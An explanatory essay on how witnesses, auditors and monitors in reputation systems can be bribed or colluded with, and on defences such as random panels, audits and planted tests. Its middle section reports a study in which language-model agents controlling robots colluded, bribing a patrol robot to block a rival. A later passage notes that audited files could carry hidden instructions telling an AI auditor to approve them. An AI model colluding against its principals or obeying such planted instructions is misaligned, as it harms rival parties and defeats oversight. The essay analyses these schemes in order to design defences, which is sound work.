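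Tirole expects that the secret payment usually isn't money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and were poor sources of information about their own shops. Witnesses and sellers can exchange favours just as easily, for instance by rating each other highly.

Tirole also argues that long relationships help such coalitions survive, and that this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and rotate civil servants. By this reasoning, a one-time buyer of a translator's services is harder to corrupt than a weekly one, but the weekly buyer knows much more about the translator's work.

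A seller can also pay a witness not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts money in advance and stops monitoring. A buyer who never opens the translated file can still report finding no mistakes, and nobody could show that the report contradicts what the buyer saw. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost.

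### Pay that the briber can't see

A bribe is a trade, so it can fail if one side doesn't know what the other will accept. Laffont and Martimort applied this idea to collusion in 1997. In *Making Corruption Harder* (2018), Ortner and Chassang suggest creating this uncertainty by varying a monitor's pay and keeping the amount secret.

Suppose a seller gains $50 by delivering a bad translation and loses $100 if the witness reports it. The system catches 10% of false reports and withholds the witness's pay when it does. A witness paid *w* therefore expects to lose 0.1*w* by lying, and accepts any bribe above that. The system has to pay every witness $500 to raise that threshold to $50, the seller's entire gain.

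Now suppose the system pays a random half of the witnesses $500 and the other half nothing, and the seller can't tell which is which. A $50 bribe would buy nearly any witness but leave the seller no profit. A one-cent bribe would buy only an unpaid witness, and the seller would lose $100 if the witness turned out to be paid. The seller's expected profit from offering one cent is therefore $50 − 0.5 × $100, or zero. Cheating is no longer profitable, and the average wage has fallen from $500 to $250.

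Ortner and Chassang derive the cheapest distribution of pay. If *g* is the gain from cheating, *k* the penalty and *q* the chance of catching a false report, then

share of witnesses paid at most w = (k − g) / (k − qw)

In the example, half the witnesses still get nothing, a third get more than $250, and the average is about $153. The saving is more than half whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain.

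Ortner and Chassang compare this with Operation Ampscam, in which New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who didn't know which inspectors were police had to choose between offering a bribe large enough to persuade any inspector and offering a small one that might lead to arrest.

The large saving depends on all witnesses being equally willing to lie. In practice, some are more reluctant than others, which already makes it hard for the seller to choose a bribe. Ortner and Chassang prove that random pay still helps if mild reluctance is more common than strong reluctance, but backfires if strong reluctance is more common. An operator is unlikely to know which is the case, and can't find out by counting complaints before and after a change, because complaints can rise whether cheating has increased or decreased.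 They propose comparing complaints from better-paid and worse-paid witnesses under the existing scheme, then making a small move towards whichever mix of pay would produce more complaints if the sellers' behaviour stayed the same.

The method also requires that witnesses can't prove what they earn, which would be difficult to ensure if the system paid them on a public blockchain. Ortner and Chassang suggest varying how closely the principal checks each monitor instead, since a monitor is unlikely to have a document proving how closely it is checked. Neither version offers much protection against a seller who owns the witnesses and sees what each account earns, because that seller can lie through the accounts without losing anything.

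### Paying AI agents to expose a plot

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward for exposing collusion among AI agents that control robots. The agents divide up tasks and may conspire to monopolise the work or block other robots. The proposal isn't about false reports, but it includes most of what a reward scheme for witnesses would need.

Each agent pays a deposit *D* when it joins. The first colluder to submit a valid report gets the deposits of the others:

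R = (n − 1) × D

The reward therefore grows with the cartel, while each member's share of the gain shrinks. With a deposit of $15, a member of the five-member cartel would earn $60 by reporting, as before. In the cartel of twenty, the reward is $285, and the *d* needed to hold the cartel together rises from 0.92 to 0.98. Because the reward comes from the colluders' deposits, an owner who exposes twenty of its own accounts only gets its own money back. This means nobody can profit by staging a fake cartel, but an owner who controls every account in a real one has no reason to report it. Liu and colleagues assume that every agent is an independent party.

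Their proof takes the worst case, in which the colluders capture all *M* tasks, each worth a profit of *u*. A cartel of two has the largest share per member and the smallest reward, so the required deposit is

D ≥ (M / 2) × u

Liu and colleagues conclude that reporting then always pays more than colluding, so no cartel can last. The proof has some gaps. It assumes that every defector receives the full reward, although the scheme pays only the first. The basic result still holds, because a lone defector collects the full reward if everyone else stays silent. The bound also omits what colluders save by shirking, which an earlier step included. It compares the reward with the profit from a fixed number of tasks, so for a cartel with no planned end, *M* would have to include all future tasks.

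Liu and colleagues first simulated ten agents, two to five of which colluded. When two agents blocked a workspace, the share of completed tasks fell from 70.5% to 62.3%, and a report restored it to 70.5%. But they had placed a whistleblower in each of these runs, so the result doesn't show that an agent would choose to report.

A second set of tests, in which language models decided whether to collude, is more informative. With no deposit, the models always colluded. With random variation turned off, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000, while DeepSeek V3.2 needed 2,000. With high variation, only a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000 brought every model's collusion rate close to zero. At a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity from reports raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% under the full scheme to 85%. Without a reward for reporting, its rate climbed back to 53% at a deposit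 of 4,000, so large penalties alone weren't a reliable deterrent.

These deposits are much smaller than the proof requires. The simulation had 1,000 tasks that paid 100 each, apparently at no cost to the agents, so half of the total payment is 50,000. The models may have been reacting to the threat of punishment rather than working out which choice paid more. If so, a different model or prompt could give quite different results.

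In a hardware test, two robot arms competed to pick up blocks while a robot car patrolled nearby. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profits to block the other arm, and the car started an auction between the two arms. With the scheme, the models wrote that they would not collude, and several offered to report others.

### False accusations and other weak points

A reward for accusing others also tempts agents to invent accusations. Under the proposal, an accuser has to put down a second deposit of *D*, which it loses if the report proves false. The system's manager checks the report by watching whether the accused do what it predicted. Suppose an agent falsely accuses *m* others, and the manager wrongly believes it with probability *p*. The lie pays on average if

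p × mD > (1 − p) × D, or p > 1 / (m + 1)

Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit makes false accusations unprofitable, but the deposit's size makes no difference because the reward grows in proportion to it. A liar who accuses four agents needs a 20% chance of success to break even, and one who accuses nineteen needs only 5%. The scheme is therefore most open to abuse when the alleged cartel is large. In the simulations, false accusers earned less than honest agents (about 6,000 compared with 7,000), but only because the manager rejected all the false accusers' reports.

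The manager's check would also work badly for witnesses. A robot that blocks a workspace has visibly done something wrong, but if nineteen buyers are accused of plotting to praise a translator and then praise him, he may just be good. To tell whether they colluded, the manager would need the buyers' messages, their payments or an independent review of the translations.

The proposal hides the whistleblower with a ring signature, which proves that somebody in a group signed a message without revealing who. Liu and colleagues put the chance of guessing the whistleblower among ten agents at 10%. But only the conspirators knew about the plot, so in a cartel of two, the other member knows who talked, and in a cartel of five, each of the others has four suspects.

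Anonymity is also Liu and colleagues' main answer to collateral, since a cartel that can't identify the traitor doesn't know whose money to take. A contract could get around this by destroying every member's collateral, including the whistleblower's, as soon as the system confiscates any member's deposit for collusion. Liu and colleagues require the reward to exceed the collateral, but the cartel can set the collateral after it has seen the reward. They acknowledge that the scheme may be less effective against irrational agents or strong coordination outside the blockchain.

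*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests using outsiders as well. Some agents could earn bounties for flagging suspicious behaviour by their peers, while "shadow agents" would watch communications and prices without competing. A shadow agent gets no share of the cartel's gain, so it has no share to lose by reporting. But it is a supervisor in Tirole's sense, so the cartel can bribe it. If *d* is 0.9, the cartel's future earnings are worth $1,000, so the cartel can easily outbid a $60 bounty.

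The paper also argues that such reports can deter collusion even if they are often uncertain, and the stability condition supports this. A place in the secure cartel of twenty that earned $100 a week was worth about $2,700. If outsiders have a 5% chance of ending the cartel each week, a place is worth only about $97, so a reward of $100 is enough to break the cartel. The operator still has to make sure that uncertain reports don't put honest sellers out of business.

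### The market for paid Amazon reviews

Sellers on Amazon have recruited real customers to give false praise. They advertise products in large private groups on Facebook and other sites, and pay people to buy them and leave positive reviews. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, summarises their research on these groups. The researchers collected data from the groups by hand and tracked the same products' ratings, reviews, sales ranks, prices and advertising on Amazon, as described in *The Market for Fake Reviews*.

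Sellers bought reviews for a wide range of products, including some that already had many reviews and high average ratings, so the practice isn't limited to newcomers and sellers with poor ratings. Buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in the average rating and the number of reviews. He and colleagues used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to separate the manipulation's effect on sales from other influences, and found that the effect was large.

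These reviewers had real accounts and had bought the product, so neither an identity check nor proof of purchase would have excluded them. They did not need to agree on anything with one another, because the seller coordinated them and could see on the product's page whether each review had appeared.

The stability condition changes when a seller pays each witness separately. If every reviewer gets $20 per period, a reviewer stays as long as 20 / (1 − *d*) is at least *R*. With a $60 reward, *d* must be at least 0.67, as in the cartel of five, but now for any number of reviewers. A seller who needs more reviewers must spend more, but none of them becomes more likely to defect because of a smaller share.

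The Facebook groups still had more people who might talk, but the groups were hardly secret, since three academics could study them. Sellers apparently had more to gain from recruiting openly than to lose from being noticed. Liu and colleagues' reward would also need a new source of money here, because the reviewers had paid no deposits. If Amazon funded it, a rival could post a fake offer in a competitor's name and collect the reward for reporting it.

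## Random selection, audits and verifiable evidence

A reward for exposing a cartel does nothing if no member wants to claim it. Some defences work even when every member stays loyal. The reputation system's operator can choose witnesses at random, audit some of their reports, or ask for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word.

### Choosing witnesses by lot

Suppose a cartel makes up 30% of a large pool of witnesses, and the system draws a panel at random to judge a seller by majority vote. The chance that exactly *k* of the *n* panel members belong to the cartel is

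C(n, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* seats out of *n*. Adding this up for every *k* above n/2 gives the chance of a cartel majority, which is 12.6% for a panel of 7 and 2.6% for a panel of 21. Other pools give quite different results:

| Cartel's share of the pool | Majority on a panel of 7 | Majority on a panel of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | about 1 in 740,000 |
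| 30% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| 45% | 39.2% | 32.1% |
| 60% | 71.0% | 82.6% |

A larger panel resembles the pool more closely, so it helps whichever side has the majority in the pool, even if that majority is honestly mistaken. If 60% of the pool checks translations with the same model, a larger panel is more likely to approve a bad translation whose mistakes that model misses.

A cartel needs even fewer seats if the rules let a minority decide. Jiang and colleagues' panel of 31, for example, can remove an item with 12 votes. If the seats came from a random draw and an attacker controlled 30% of the pool, the attacker would get 12 or more seats in about 19% of draws.

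Choosing witnesses at random doesn't help if the seller has filled the pool with false ones. The translation seller has ten honest reports and 20 false ones, so a panel of seven drawn from those 30 witnesses would have a false majority 86% of the time. The pool has to consist of people the seller didn't choose, such as registered reviewers who each buy a small job from a randomly assigned seller. Existing customers report for free, but 21 reviewers who each buy a $50 job would cost $1,050.

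Nobody should be able to control the draw, either. If one party could quietly repeat it, a cartel with 30% of the pool would need only about 38 attempts on average to get a majority on a panel of 21, which a computer could make instantly. To prevent this, the seller and the relying party can each choose a secret number, publish a digital fingerprint that commits them to it, and then reveal the number. The sum of the two numbers determines the panel. Whoever reveals second can work out the panel before revealing and refuse to continue, so a refusal has to count as a loss.

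The seller shouldn't learn who is on the panel before it votes. Otherwise the seller can wait for the draw and bribe four of the seven members, which is much cheaper than bribing most of a pool of a thousand.

### How often to check

Suppose a witness can gain *B* by filing a false report and has put down a stake *S*. The system checks each report against the truth with probability *q*. If it catches a lie, the witness loses the stake and doesn't get *B*. Lying then earns (1 − q)B − qS on average, which is negative if

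q > B / (B + S)

With a $5 bribe and a $45 stake, the system has to check more than 10% of reports. If an expert charges $30 to check a translation, checking costs an average of about $3 per report submitted. The threshold rises to B/S, or 11%, if the witness gets the bribe in advance and keeps it when caught.

Doubling the stake to $90 roughly halves the number of checks. If an honest witness is wrong one time in ten and loses the stake whenever a check reveals a mistake, the witness's average loss rises only slightly, from about 45 cents per report to 47 cents. The system has to pay at least that much to keep honest witnesses, and it also has to find witnesses who can afford to lock up $90.

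The calculation changes when *B* is the gain of a whole cartel. Suppose a seller owns 20 accounts and uses them to file 20 false reports, which win it a $5,000 job. The seller weighs the $5,000 against all 20 stakes, which total $900. If one check can expose all 20 reports, the system has to make that check more than 5,000/5,900, or about 85%, of the time to deter the seller. With a 10% chance of a check, the stakes would have to total $45,000, or $2,250 per account. That is 50 times the $45 stake that an operator would have set with only $5 bribes in mind.

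Filing more false reports can also make the cartel more likely to have one selected. If the system selects each report independently with probability 10%, the chance that it selects at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, just above the 85% needed. But this deters the seller only if all 20 accounts lose their stakes when one report is found to be false. That might be fair if they all described the same file, but buyers usually describe different jobs, and one bad translation doesn't show that the other 19 buyers lied. Taking everyone's stake would punish honest customers whenever a good seller did one bad job.

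The formula also assumes that the auditor tells the truth. A seller with $5,000 to gain can afford to offer the auditor a share.

### Auditors whom the plants didn't choose

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best field evidence on corrupt auditors. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors probably weren't taking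 all the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years, 240 of which stayed under the old system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

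Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

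The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but didn't eliminate them. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the limit for smoke particles, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Better auditors don't seem to explain the improvement, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one.

The plants responded to the more truthful reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. A few extreme readings under the old system account for part of the difference in average pollution,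 and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

Every plant under the new system got all the changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the sample was too small to test them separately, and that some of them probably wouldn't work alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher pay and a secret payment from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Random assignment wouldn't help if the fee were too low to cover the readings.

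The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised re-checks could happen there too.

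Each plant had only one auditor, so false reports fell by 80% without any additional witnesses. A marketplace could copy this arrangement by charging every seller a fee and using it to pay randomly assigned reviewers. The results may not carry over fully, because these auditors were certified firms with future work to lose. With a 20% chance of a check, the audit formula requires a stake of more than four times the gain from lying. An account that can be replaced for a few cents has no such stake unless its owner puts down a deposit.

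Inspection also gives the subject a reason to behave well only while being watched. The auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls just for that day. A translator could also take more care over a job that looks like a test.

### Planting the mistake

The engineering colleges could have lied too, and checking them would have required another inspector. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010; journal version 2012) describes a way to avoid an endless chain of monitors.

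In the opening example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to count the till each night and tell her if the money doesn't match the bills. If she pays him for finding a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will get him paid.

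The same method could test witnesses. Suppose an operator plants a serious mistake in 10% of the translations it sends a witness to check, and checking each file costs the witness $1 in effort. Under Rahman's formula, the operator pays 1/0.9, or $1.11, for a report of "good" on a clean file, and 1/0.1, or $10, for a report of "bad" on a file with a planted mistake. A witness that checks every file earns an average of $2 per file, or $1 after the cost of effort. One that always reports "good" without checking earns 0.9 × $1.11, or $1, and one that always reports "bad" earns 0.1 × $10, also $1. All three strategies net the same amount, so slightly higher payments make checking the best choice.

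Rarer tests need larger rewards. If the operator plants a mistake in only 1% of files, it has to pay $100 for each planted mistake the witness finds.

The operator also has to know that the other files are clean. This is a reasonable assumption in Rahman's model, because the worker's pay depends on the monitor's report, so the worker shirks only when told to. But some sellers do bad work without being told to, and under these payments a witness that honestly reported it would earn nothing. So the operator should use these payments only for files it already knows to be good or bad, and pay a fixed amount for the rest. This resembles Gao and colleagues' random checks against a trusted evaluator, but the operator doesn't need an expert to judge a mistake it planted itself.

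Rahman gives several real examples. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes in images whose quality is known. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand the wallets in. They have also run fake gambling operations to see whether officers would ask for protection money.

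An operator could similarly offer witnesses fake bribes. Witnesses would then have to consider that a real offer might be a test, which would make it harder for a seller to recruit strangers. Fake bribes wouldn't affect 20 accounts that the seller already owns.

The method fails if the monitor can tell which cases are tests. In Rahman's main model, the owner of a business sometimes secretly tells a worker to shirk, and the monitor has to notice. If the worker warns the monitor, neither needs to make an effort. Rahman designs payments that give the worker no gain from revealing the secret for free, but finds that with only one worker, no payments can stop the monitor from buying it. An operator testing witnesses should therefore plant the mistakes without the seller's help, as Ann does. Cartel members can still compare the files they receive, and a witness that recognises the files with planted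 mistakes can report honestly on those and lie about the rest.

The operator may also cheat to keep the money, by falsely claiming that a witness failed a test. It can allay this suspicion by publishing a fingerprint of each correct answer before the witness reports, which would expose any later change to the answer.

### Feedback tied to a payment

Other evidence requires no judgement. Anyone can look up a payment on a public blockchain, so a reputation system could accept reports only from buyers who have paid the seller. ERC-8004 lets reviewers include a proof of payment, but almost none do. The proof goes in a separate file outside the blockchain. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the registry's contract stores only the score, its labels and whether the reviewer has withdrawn it. Another contract could check the payment before relying on a rating only if someone supplied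 the file.

A genuine proof shows that one wallet paid another at a certain time, but not what the buyer received or whether the two wallets have different owners. If the translation seller pays itself $100 for each of 12 invented jobs, it gets the $1,200 back and loses only the transaction fees. A marketplace that kept 5% of every payment would raise the cost to $60, but honest sellers would pay the 5% too.

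Proof of payment protects much better against false blame than against false praise, because the attacker has to pay the competitor. To file 20 false bad reports about a competitor that charges $100 per job, a rival has to pay it $2,000, and gets only 20 translations in return. A clever rival will look for the competitor's cheapest service. The system can prevent this by giving less weight to bad reports about small jobs. It shouldn't give more weight to good reports about large jobs without another safeguard, because a seller can make its payments to itself as large as it likes.

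### Auditing inside protected hardware

To find out whether a translation is any good, somebody has to read it, and the seller's clients may not want strangers to read their documents. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, proposes having an AI agent read private files inside protected hardware and answer simple questions about them. Such hardware, known as a trusted execution environment, is meant to stop even the machine's owner from looking inside a running program or altering it. It also signs a statement of which program is running. An audit works as follows:

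1. The party under audit computes a fingerprint of every file and sends the auditor a signed list.
2. The auditor, whose code is public, runs in the protected hardware. Both sides check the signed statement to confirm that it is the right program.
3. The relying party's own agent breaks a broad question into many small ones. The auditor can list, search and read the files, but can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".
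4. The auditor compares each file with the list and stops if the fingerprints don't match. Both sides sign a running record in which every step depends on the one before, so neither can alter it later.

Each answer is one of four, so it reveals at most two bits. With a limit of 40 questions, the relying party learns at most 80 bits per session, far too little to reconstruct the files.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers. The system found that the code fully implemented the paper in 18 cases, partly in two and not at all in one. Rowstron then paired each set of code with the wrong paper. For all 21 pairs, the system answered "no" both when asked whether the code implemented the paper and when asked whether the paper's results came from the code.

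A wrong paper is easy to spot, so this test doesn't show how the system would handle a careful fraud. An early draft of Rowstron's own paper provided better evidence. The draft described limits on the number of questions, but the code didn't yet include those limits, and the system detected that they were missing.

Its judgements of quality were less consistent. Three questions were about the code alone, such as whether it seemed complete and whether its cryptography was correct. The code was the same in both runs, yet 18 of the 63 answers to these questions changed. Rowstron describes this as less than 20% of the answers, but it is 29% of the answers to these three questions.

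As a further check, Rowstron gave the same questions to Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the files. It disagreed with 11 of the 105 answers from the run with the correct papers. In one case, the auditor had judged a project complete, but Gemini CLI found that its source files were empty skeletons. Both systems ran on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so they may make the same mistakes, and their agreement on the other 94 answers is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be.

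Even with perfect hardware, the signatures prove only that a particular program read particular files and gave particular answers. The party under audit supplies the files, so a translator could submit its 20 best translations and receive an accurate report that they were excellent, even if the rest of its work was poor.

The files could also contain hidden instructions telling the auditor to approve them. Rowstron accepts that the auditor can't avoid reading these, and relies on the signed record to preserve the evidence. That record may deter a company that a client can sue, but not an anonymous seller that can open another account.

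The prototype, like the old system in Gujarat, gives the party under audit influence over the choice of examiner. Small models can run entirely inside the protected hardware, but for better results the auditor sends material to a large model elsewhere, and the party under audit supplies the access key for the model it prefers. A seller could therefore try several models on its files beforehand and choose the most lenient. Both sides also have to trust the company that runs the large model. Rowstron's computer lacked the protected hardware, so the experiments only imitated it.

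Each audit in the first run took between 20 and 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model. An audit that long could be worthwhile before signing a $5,000 contract, but not before buying a service that costs one cent.

The relying party can make it harder for the seller to show only its best work. If every buyer signs a fingerprint of the file it receives and links that fingerprint to the payment, the relying party can pick 20 payments at random and ask the seller for the matching files. Any file the seller can't produce counts as a failure. But the seller can add payments to itself for excellent translations, so the relying party still needs to pick from a set of payments that the seller hasn't added to.

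### Conduct that leaves no record

Some misconduct won't appear in any payment or delivered file. A translator might show a confidential manuscript to a rival publisher, or break a promise made over the phone. An auditor could read every page of the translation and find nothing wrong.

Planted tests can catch some leaks. A publisher could give each translator a manuscript with slightly different wording, so that a leaked copy would reveal its source. But if a translator only describes the plot to a rival, there is no copy to trace. The publisher will find out only if someone who heard the conversation reports it, and will then have to decide whether to believe that witness.
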